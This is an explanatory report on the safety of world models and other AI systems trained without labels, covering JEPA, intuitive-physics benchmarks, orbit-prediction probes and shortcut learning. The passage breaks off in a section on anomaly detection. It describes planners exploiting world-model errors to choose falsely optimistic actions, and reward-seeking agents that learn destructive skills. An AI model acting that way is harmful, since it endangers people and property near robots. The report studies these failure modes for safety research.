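# The safety of AI systems that learn without labels from video, sensors and simulation

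## What are these systems, and what does "unsupervised" mean here?

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from data that nobody has labelled. In the more familiar supervised learning, a person labels every example with the right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a mug, and the system learns to reproduce those answers. Labels cost money, and most of what cameras and sensors record will never be labelled. Researchers have therefore built systems that learn from raw video, sensor readings or the record of their own movements. Some of these systems predict how a scene will change. Others use such predictions to plan, or explore their surroundings without a task. Many are intended for robots and vehicles, where a wrong prediction can cause physical harm.

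The word "unsupervised" is a little misleading, because any learning system needs a signal that marks one attempt as better than another. The signal can come from withheld data. The developer hides part of a recording, such as the next second of a video, and trains the model to predict it. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the training targets come from the data and not from human labels. The signal can also come from the agent, which computes a reward for itself, for example for reaching a situation it has rarely met. This intrinsic reward doesn't depend on a task. Or a designer can write the reward, such as one point whenever a mug is on the shelf and nothing otherwise. Learning by trial and error from a reward is called reinforcement learning. In its ordinary form, the person training the model sets the reward, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds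 six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.

The systems whose safety is at issue learn by predicting withheld data or by pursuing intrinsic reward. A reward specified by a designer also matters once someone adds it. This happens often, because a robot that has learned from video how objects move is of little use until someone gives it a task. Even without labels, people choose the videos, decide what to hide and define what counts as novel.

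By this test, the first training stage of a chatbot is also self-supervised, because the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. But the people who wrote that text had already sorted the world into named things, and data such as pixels and joint angles do not come sorted in this way. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports roboticist Martin Hebert's remark that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug, a task that involves geometry, hand movement and contact.

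Most of these systems contain a world model, but researchers disagree about what the term means. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher and founder of the company World Labs, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta until he founded AMI Labs, said on a podcast that he means something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Li sorts world models by output: renderers produce pixels, simulators predict how states change and planners propose actions. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) objects that one internal model can produce all three outputs, so sorting by output doesn't explain what the model itself is. The team instead defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. For questions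 of safety, a simpler definition close to LeCun's is enough. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action.

### Predicting in a compressed state

A robot arm is bolted to a table, with a camera above it and a mug and a cardboard box within reach. Each camera image, at 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, consists of 196,608 numbers. The encoder of a latent world model takes the history h, which contains all images so far and all commands already sent to the motors, and computes z = e(h). This z is the latent state, a compressed list of numbers in which the model stores what it has observed. The encoder needs the history because a single image can leave out relevant objects. If the arm has pushed the mug behind the box, the latest image doesn't show the mug, and only earlier images record where it went.

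The transition model, written p(z' | z, a), gives the probability of each possible next latent state z' if the arm carries out action a in state z. It gives probabilities because the same push may tip the mug over or only slide it. Another component predicts the reward r. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula that can also predict the next observation, a safety cost and whether the episode has ended.

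Training the encoder and the transition model requires only a log of what the arm did and what the camera recorded. At each step, training compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image, and adjusts both components to reduce the difference. In the Dreamer models, which followed an earlier system called PlaNet, a decoder must also rebuild the image from the latent state, which stops the encoder from discarding too much information. The trained model can use each prediction as the starting point for the next. The resulting sequence of predicted future states is called a rollout, and only its first state is based on a real image.

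The information the latent state retains depends on the training signal. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, has no decoder and learns only what helps it predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves. This suits board games, but Wang and colleagues warn that two histories can look the same for predicting reward and still differ in something that determines whether an action is safe. If the designer rewards the arm only for the mug's position, for instance, the latent state need not distinguish an empty mug from one full of hot coffee. Engineers cannot check this by looking at the state, because it is a list of unnamed numbers. They usually use a linear probe, a simple linear predictor trained to read a known quantity, such as the mug's weight, from the latent state.

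### Predicting without pixels

LeCun has argued since 2022 that rebuilding images is the wrong exercise altogether, because it spends a model's capacity on wood grain, flicker and shadow. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a model that predicts the latent state of missing or future data instead of its pixels. Let x be the part of the arm's video that the model receives and y the part that the developer hides. An encoder e turns both into latent states, and a predictor g tries to get from one to the other. Training minimises the squared distance

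‖g(e(x)) − e(y)‖².

If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input, the predictor can output them too, and the distance is zero even though the model has learned nothing. Engineers call this collapse and have several remedies. One is to compute the target with a second encoder, ē, which training does not adjust directly. Instead, it is a slow average of the main encoder, updated by ē ← τē + (1 − τ)e, with τ just below 1. A constant output would still score perfectly, but in practice training tends not to reach it. A more explicit remedy rules out a constant output by adding a penalty whenever a number in the latent state hardly varies from one video to the next. It also penalizes two numbers that carry the same information.

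The simplest way to prevent collapse is to take an encoder that has already been trained and keep it frozen. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a preprint in which Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun did this with two pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, and trained only a small predictor on top. A frozen encoder cannot collapse during the new training, but the predictor cannot recover information that the encoder fails to capture.

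For a robot, the predictor also needs the action as an input, so some recordings must include motor commands. The common kind of action-conditioned JEPA predicts an average outcome. If the mug tips over in half of all pushes and slides in the rest, the average may match neither. The preprint proposes a correction, which Head Topics explains with a boat. The model predicts where the boat will land after steering left, but the boat lands two metres downstream of that point because of a current that the model has no record of. To estimate where it would have landed after steering right, one adds the same two metres to the prediction for steering right. The preprint justifies this only for short time steps, over which the effects of steering and of the current add up.

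Researchers still disagree about whether world models should reconstruct pixels. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026), a July report on Pascale Fung of AMI Labs, says in its summary line that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models. The Shanghai team agree that exact pixels should not be the final aim, but they value reconstruction for showing what a compressed state has lost, and they want tests to decide. Some designs fall in between. PAN 2, an open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video from it, so that people can check the prediction against what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

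### Learning actions from video that records none

Internet video adds another difficulty because it shows things moving but has no record of commands. To get around this, one component of Google DeepMind's first Genie model compares successive frames and has to summarise the change between them as one of a handful of codes. A single code cannot hold a whole picture, so the codes come to stand for the most common changes between frames, such as a movement to the left. A second component predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. After training, a user or another program picks the codes, and the model generates the resulting frames one by one.

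Applied to the robot arm, the method would need only footage of arms at work, and it would produce a video of the table that a person could steer. Somebody would still have to find out which code corresponds to which motor command, and the two might not match neatly. Computer games are easier because players' actions can be recorded along with their results. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reports that the company General Intuition and its partner Kyutai trained a model called MIRA on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League. MIRA simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' key presses.

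Genie 4, the latest version of Genie, is no longer purely a video model. Users describe a world in text or supply an image, then type to change the weather or add people while the simulation runs. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that the system relies on Google's Gemini models to keep a scene coherent. A tester who finds a fault therefore has to work out whether the video model or the attached language model caused it.

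### Exploring without a task

If we remove the task, we can instead give the arm a reward equal to the error of its world model's last prediction. At first, nearly everything the arm does brings a reward. When it nudges the mug, the mug rolls in a way the model did not predict, and the training procedure makes nudging more likely. After hundreds of nudges, the model predicts the roll well, so the reward for nudging shrinks and the arm gets more reward by turning to the box. The world model improves along the way, because the reward keeps leading the arm to things the model predicts poorly.

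Skill discovery uses intrinsic reward to teach an agent many distinguishable behaviours. A common method gives the agent a random number, say from one to ten, at the start of each attempt. A second network predicts the number from the agent's behaviour, and the agent is rewarded when the prediction is correct. The agent therefore has to behave differently for each number, so the arm may learn to push left for one, lift for another and sweep everything off the table for a third. A designer can later select among these skills or train a new one that builds on them. None of the rewards just described includes a penalty for breaking the mug.

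### Three uses of a world model

Wang and colleagues distinguish between using a model to plan, to learn from imagination and to evaluate other systems. In planning, the robot uses the model while it works. A planner is the part of an agent that compares possible action sequences and picks one. It might draw 500 random sequences of ten arm movements, compute a rollout for each and score the final states, either by predicted reward or by their distance from the latent state of a photograph that shows the mug on the shelf. With a goal photograph, nobody has to write a reward. The arm carries out only the first movement of the best sequence, then the camera takes a new image and the planner starts again.

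The danger in this procedure is model exploitation, which means choosing actions that look good only because the model or simulator is wrong about them. A search through hundreds of options tends to find one that the model rates too optimistically. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. Its internal state no longer represents the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have no time left to stop.

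Learning from imagination uses a world model to train a policy, the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, quoted by ETN from a conference in Helsinki, says a world model predicts that a car will turn if the driver turns the wheel, while an action model (a policy) decides how to turn it. Dreamer trains its policy on large numbers of rollouts instead of real attempts. Mitchell argues for practising in simulation because nobody can teach a car to avoid collisions by driving it into a wall again and again. The finished policy may run without the world model, but it can still carry over the model's mistakes. It may also meet distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. If the arm has practised only with empty mugs, a full one is out of distribution.

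In evaluation, engineers use the world model in place of reality to test something else, such as a policy they do not yet trust near people. This permits a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions change what it observes next. A recorded video does not allow this, because it plays the same way whatever the policy does. The Indian Express, citing TechCrunch, reports that the car maker Rivian bought the simulation company Third Dimension for its self-driving tests. Wang and colleagues say such evidence requires that the simulated situations cover those of real use and that the evaluating model be sufficiently independent of the system under test. If the model and the system learned from the same recordings, both may lack the same rare event, and the test will then pass a policy that fails on the road.

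Developers can also combine these uses. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* mentions an experiment in which a Gemini language model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated those steps in real time, to rehearse them before any trial with a real robot.

### Robot models that imitate people

Many robots run on a different kind of model, called a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a language model that also accepts images, then train it on recordings of human operators steering a robot through chores, each with an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf". The training target at each moment is the command the operator sent, so the operator in effect labels the data. The model learns what a person would do next, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen to the mug.

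Training on human demonstrations has advantages for safety, because the behaviour starts from things people did and people can read the instruction. It also limits the model to what people have demonstrated, and demonstrations are scarce. Mitchell says robotics has no stock of data comparable to the text on the internet, and the Shanghai team do not expect robot hardware to produce one in the foreseeable future. This shortage is the main practical argument for learning without labels, and the team recommend starting from internet video and refining the model on a small set of robot recordings. Some newer systems predict future states and actions together, and Wang and colleagues note that this blurs the boundary between forecasting and acting.

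### Who builds them

AMI Labs is the company most closely tied to the JEPA idea. LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he has since raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding. In July 2026 he argued on stage in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

World Labs works mainly on three-dimensional scenes, and its product Marble builds one from a few images. The chipmaker AMD announced on 28 September 2026 that it would buy the company for about $8.2 billion in shares. The deal closed on 13 November, according to a financial site cited in Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). AMD expects the research to help it plan future chips, as CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reports, and World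 Labs is aiming at robotics and simulation. AMD's larger rival Nvidia already offers Cosmos, a family of open world models. In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for distributing open models, for $12.93 billion, a purchase that Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* mentions alongside the AMD deal.

Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, only partly fits this report's subject. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, so its agents learn mainly from a reward that the trainer sets. Silver chose this approach because he considers language models limited by the human knowledge they start from. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* explains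 that his agents are also supposed to use world models, learning from experience for months or years and predicting the results of their actions.

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. The company wants simulations for training robots and other agents, and it sees world simulation as a step towards artificial general intelligence. It says Genie 4 simulates aerodynamics and collisions accurately and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. Details can still drift over longer runs, according to a summary of press coverage in The Free Press Journal.

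## Does predicting the world well mean having learned how it works?

A planner depends on its world model most when it considers an action that no recording shows. Suppose every training video of the robot arm shows it pushing an empty mug across the middle of the table. One model might predict these videos well because its latent state tracks weight and friction, and another because it has learned that pushed mugs nearly always slide about ten centimetres. Both would score the same on similar videos, and only a test with a full mug, or a mug at the table's edge, would tell them apart. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have devised more direct tests, but the results conflict.

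### The surprise test

Developmental psychologists use a method called violation of expectation to find out what infants expect. They show infants two scenes that differ in one respect. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the far side, and in the other it never reappears. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists infer that the infants expected the ball to go on existing.

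Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a JEPA that Meta trained on ordinary video. The model predicts the latent state of a clip's later frames from its first frames. The distance between this prediction and the actual latent state is the model's "surprise". Training minimises essentially the same distance, so the test requires no labels and no further training. They compute the surprise for a possible and an impossible version of the same scene and count the pair as correct if the impossible version has the larger surprise. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

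V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel without training on any of them. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. So did two language models that accept video, which the researchers asked to pick the impossible clip. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned latent state is enough to acquire intuitive physics, without any built-in notion of an object. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports that V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, and their own simplified variant also pass this kind of test.

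These averages hide large differences between physical principles. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects need support, against 58% for untrained networks. Untrained networks beat chance, so some paired clips must differ in ways that can be detected without learning. The smaller V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or solidity in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. These gaps are a problem for a robot arm working among mugs and boxes. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model's frame rate is too low to capture precise contact.

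The scores also depend on settings that, in real use, someone would have to choose before seeing the event. For each physical principle and each model, the researchers used whichever number of past frames gave the best result, and they describe the scores as the best achievable. *Time-JEPA* (2026) instead applied one fixed setting to all of GRASP, and the original V-JEPA averaged 50.7%. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, so the choice of frames may not explain the whole gap. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that, on IntPhys, the test works best with latent states from the middle of the encoder.

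### A harder benchmark

A few months after the V-JEPA result, a Meta group that included some of the same researchers published *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a successor to IntPhys. It tested models on four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move without jumps and do not pass through one another. Most models performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect.

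In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) report that three V-JEPA models scored at or near chance (50%) on intuitive physics, while people score 96.44%. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. A model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. The researchers trained the third model themselves on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children, to see whether a child's view of the world would help, but it scored 50%. They suspect that the model also needed a record of the child's own movements, which a camera alone doesn't supply.

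IntPhys 2 differs from IntPhys mostly in its scenery, adding moving shadows and light, natural occlusion and moving cameras. These changes can make a violation harder to detect because the usual surprise score is an average over the whole picture. V-JEPA divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. If a vanished ball would have filled four of them, the violation affects about 2% of the average, and a panning camera makes the rest of the image harder to predict. Su and colleagues found that the error rose and fell almost identically in the possible and impossible versions, so the comparison between them was very sensitive to noise. A robot's camera also moves under changing light, so a 98% score on IntPhys is a poor guide to how the same model would do in a kitchen.

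A model can score low on a surprise test even if its latent state contains the right information, because its prediction error may not reflect that information. To check, researchers train a probe on clips labelled possible or impossible, which is an easier test because the probe learns from the answers. Most of the 2026 figures for IntPhys 2 come from such probes. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports 57.9% from the latent states of V-JEPA 2 on scenes that the probe had not trained on, and 50.0% from simple colour and movement statistics.

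More elaborate probes get higher scores, but those scores are harder to interpret. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41% with a linear probe and 78% with one that could compare different moments of the clip. Several models in that study scored around 35%, whereas guessing on a balanced yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so the figures are more useful for comparing probes than for judging the models. A powerful probe may also learn some of the physics from its labels, so its score can overstate what the video model learned.

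Video generators, which produce pictures instead of latent states, give similar results. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed three generators and four video encoders, including V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2 every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%, well below its results on IntPhys and InfLevel. The generators did slightly better on solidity, and the encoders did better on whether objects keep their properties. So a generator's internal state holds about as much information on physical plausibility as an encoder's. The probes don't show whether a generator's pictures would obey the laws of motion for a ball heavier or faster than any in its training videos. Testing that would require generating such scenes and measuring the motion in them.

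### What the prediction error responds to

A model can get the right answer from the wrong part of a scene. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation of physics becomes visible and compared the prediction error there with the average over the whole clip. Their main example was a small V-JEPA early in its training on video from cameras worn by infants. Judged by the average, it got 66 of 150 pairs right. In 19 of those 66, the error at the violation pointed the wrong way, and unrelated parts of the scene produced the correct answer. This is a shortcut, an incidental feature that gives right answers in testing but fails when conditions change. In another 24 pairs, the error at the violation pointed the right way but the average did not. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs at the end of training, but they had agreed just as often before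 training began, so agreement alone doesn't mean the model has learned any physics.

Hristov and colleagues designed a more direct check. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each scene the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Physically, the ball should stop at the platform and fall through the opening. If V-JEPA 2's prediction error tracked physical law, it should have been higher for the falling ball in the platform scene and for the stopping ball in the opening scene. Instead, the stopping ball had the higher average error in both, as if the model predicted that the ball would keep falling whatever lay beneath it.

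The researchers then looked for a single error threshold that would separate possible from impossible clips. The threshold that worked best on separate calibration scenes flagged about 69% of possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which a ball came to rest on the platform. Prediction error is an obvious candidate for an alarm that stops a robot when something unexpected happens, but with this threshold the robot would stop whenever a falling mug landed on the table. The experiment covers one family of simple synthetic scenes, and V-JEPA 2 may do better elsewhere.

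Three models that take actions as input, LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, had larger errors when Hristov and colleagues gave them an action that didn't match the outcome that followed. Their predictions therefore depend on what the agent does, as planning requires. Changing an object's colour, which doesn't affect the physics, also raised the error. In DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, it raised the error more than a wrong action did, with each increase measured from its own test's baseline. A high error could therefore mean that the robot arm has misjudged a push, or only that an object looks different.

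### Orbits without gravity

With video, nobody can write down everything that a perfect model should have learned. With planets, physicists can. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between planet and sun,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also answers questions that have nothing to do with the shape of an orbit.

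In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues examined whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated 10 million sequences, each listing the positions of the sun and planets of one solar system at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position with self-supervised learning. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

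The researchers developed the inductive bias probe to find out what lay behind this accuracy. A learning system that has only a few examples must guess how to extend them, and its inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to arrive at. If the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, a little extra training should lead it to rules that depend on the solar system's state, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers therefore invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, and they fine-tune, or further train, a separate copy of the model on a small dataset for each task. They then compare the copies' answers on new inputs to see whether inputs in the same state get the same answer and inputs in different states get different ones. The answers need not be correct, because a small dataset is compatible with several rules.

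For yes-or-no tasks, the probe yields two numbers. Let φ(x) be the true state behind input x, and m(x) the answer from a copy trained on a randomly chosen task. Then

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB is low if the model separates inputs that belong together, and D-IB is low if it merges inputs that differ. Both scores are needed because a model that always answered "yes" would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. For continuous quantities, the test measures how well the answer to one input predicts the answer to another across all copies, and compares the result with that of an oracle, a model that receives the true state directly.

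In the orbit experiment they used 100 such tasks. The transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. They also fine-tuned it to predict force, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and its predictions were poor. Next they trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. One result was

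F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)).

The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include the distance. For the oracle, it found Newton's law every time. A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, so the strange formulas are weaker evidence than the inaccurate force predictions. Together, though, the tests make it hard to argue that the transformer had learned one general law of gravity.

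Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models learn enough to do their training task and little more. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in recorded games, and the move each network rated most likely was legal about 90% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to output the current board, it often got squares wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Networks that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better when trained on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

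The robot arm's model might likewise keep enough information about the mug to predict the next frame but lack what a new task requires. Its accuracy on familiar pushes would not reveal this, just as the score of 0.9999 did not reveal it in the orbit example.

### A Newtonian model with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring codes stand for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had only partly reconstructed this geometry, which it needed to compute distances and therefore gravity. They fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up quickly, and the predicted paths sent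 planets into the sun or off to infinity, so they added noise to the past positions during training to teach the model to correct such errors.

With these two changes the transformer predicted orbits well, but as Kepler did, by their elliptical shape rather than by the forces. A linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal state almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces only at about 0.9. The third change cut the context, the stretch of past positions available to the model, from 100 steps to two. The probe then recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse at only about 0.9.

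Two steps suffice because of the form of Newton's laws, in which force determines acceleration. Writing r(t) for the planet's position at time t, Δt for a short interval and a for the acceleration that gravity causes at that position, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(r(t)).

Two past positions determine everything on the right-hand side, but they are too few to fit an ellipse reliably, so the network almost has to compute something like the force.

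The long-context model predicted better because it fits its ellipse to many points, which makes it less sensitive to noise in any one of them. A developer who chose between the two models by prediction error would pick this Keplerian one. But if a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse. A model that calculates forces could account for this by adding the second star's pull. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism can handle situations outside its training data, but they did not test this.

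Their evidence is also narrower than that of the experiment they were responding to. Every planet in their data circles the same sun, and a linear probe can find a quantity only if the researcher knows to look for it. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their two-step model would learn the right force law from a few examples. More importantly, the two-step model works because a planet's recent positions contain everything relevant about its future. That isn't true of the robot's table, where a model that remembers only two frames would have no record of a mug the arm pushed behind the box five seconds ago. Researchers could choose the right memory length for planets because they already knew Newton's laws.

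### When a model provably recovers the world's variables

A mathematical guarantee would be better than a run of experiments, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves one for a simple kind of JEPA. LeJEPA prevents collapse by requiring the latent states, taken over all the training data, to follow a Gaussian distribution (the familiar bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. It is also trained to give similar latent states to two related views, such as neighbouring frames of a video.

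Let s be the list of N quantities that really describe a scene, for instance the angles of a robot's joints. An unknown process turns s into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state z, which the theorem assumes also has N numbers. The theorem applies if the quantities in s are independent of one another, each follows a bell curve, and they change from one view to the next according to

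s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two views are. Training minimises the average of ‖z′ − z‖² under the condition that z is Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that this average cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if

z = Qs,

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The model must then have recovered the true quantities, apart from the direction of its axes.

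The proof compares linear and curved functions of s. Since the spread of z is fixed, making z and z′ similar amounts to making them as correlated as possible. A part of z that is linear in s has a correlation of ρ with its next value, a quadratic part has ρ², a cubic part ρ³, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any curvature therefore lowers the correlation, so training removes the curvature. The researchers checked their proofs with the program Lean, taking some standard background results as given.

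Rotations preserve distances, so if z = Qs, the distance between a predicted latent state and that of a goal photograph equals the true distance between the scenes. This is useful for the planner, which compares the two latent states. A further theorem states that the best plan in the latent state is also the best plan in the world for any cost function that rotation leaves unchanged.

Klindt and colleagues prove that among all worlds with independent quantities, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only the Gaussian one guarantees a linear recovery. With another distribution, the encoder may still preserve the order of values, such as left to right, but stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Real scenes easily break the conditions. A mug is usually either upright or on its side, and rarely in between. A drawer stops at the end of its rail. The mug and the box cannot occupy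 the same spot, so their positions are not independent. The researchers argue that many relevant quantities are sums of small influences, which tend towards a bell curve, but they acknowledge that this argument is not evidence.

An experiment by Klindt and colleagues shows how much the theorem's conditions matter. They trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they chose the joint angles at random to match the theorem, the encoder recovered them with an R² of 0.95. When the images came from an agent reaching for targets, with the same arm and rendering method, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5, although single joints did better. The agent's movements broke several of the conditions because its poses clustered in a few regions and one joint changed faster than the other. Plans made with this second encoder also took longer routes. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend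 training on data from near-random movement. Most recordings of robots at work are far from random because the robot is trying to complete a task.

The theorem covers only the encoder of a world model. A model used for planning must also learn what each action does, and no proof yet covers that part.

Klindt and colleagues do allow for imperfect training. If the training loss misses its minimum by δ and the spread of z is off by ε, the error obeys

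average of ‖z − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

This bound still depends on the assumption that the world is Gaussian, and it limits only the average error over the training distribution. Rare situations contribute little to that average, so an encoder could satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong about a mug at the edge of the table.

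## What can a model trained without labels overlook?

An encoder can be accurate on average and still omit a detail that makes an action unsafe, such as a crack in a mug or a hand reaching across the table. Its latent state can hold only part of what a camera records, and training it to predict hidden data does not give dangerous details priority over harmless ones.

Whether a feature matters depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, meaning a correlation between the right answer and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. In the survey's example, a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the model can score well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed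 by a lake. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water would be relevant and relying on the bird would be a shortcut.

Self-supervised learning doesn't train a model for a specific end task, so nothing in training marks a feature as relevant or spurious. Which features matter becomes clear only when someone builds a bird classifier or a robot on top of the model. Labels tie training to a distinction that a person cares about, but a model can still learn shortcuts from them because they give the right answer without showing how to reach it.

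Shortcuts are also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small changes in his handler's expression and posture, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts.

### Text on the X-rays

In their August 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in models trained without task labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work. The preprint's first experiment imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had few X-rays of infected patients. The researchers combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a GitHub collection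 that drew on many sources and included all the COVID cases. They passed the images through PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, and trained a classifier on its output.

The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on 70 COVID-positive and 70 negative test images. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the negative ones. That rate is imprecise because it comes from ten errors on only 25 images. Still, the GitHub images are closer to the variety a hospital would see, and the overall score did not show how much worse the classifier did on them.

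To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined why PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays as similar. The model turns images x and x′ into lists of numbers Φ(x) and Φ(x′), and their similarity is the dot product

y = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩,

which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A method called BiLRP works backwards through the network's layers and divides y among pairs of image regions, one from each X-ray. In the COVID-positive pairs the researchers show, the similarity came from text-like annotations printed on both images. The classifier had inherited this reliance on text, which didn't help it separate positive from negative GitHub images.

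PubMedCLIP learns to match images with captions, and printed text in the images helps with that matching. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore also tested SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone. Both models learn to produce similar representations of two versions of a picture, made by cropping and recolouring it. When the researchers compared photographs of fish that also showed people, the similarity came from the people, and the models hardly responded to the fish. This is probably because a person in the centre of a photograph remains in most crops, which is enough to match the two versions.

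The researchers restricted the test to photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes, so that the presence of a person no longer helped to identify the species. Accuracy with Barlow Twins, a method that trains without labels, fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. Accuracy with a network of the same design trained with labels fell from 86.2% to 84.2%.

### Better images, more missed defects

The second case concerns factory inspection. Defects are rare and varied, so developers often train a detector only on pictures of good products and have it flag anything unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues used a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which gives an image x the anomaly score

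o(x) = softmin over j of ‖x − uⱼ‖²,

where the uⱼ are the training images and softmin is a smoothed minimum. The score is therefore roughly the squared distance to the most similar good product, and a score above a threshold means a defect. On five kinds of product, including bottles, pills and wood, the detector averaged an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

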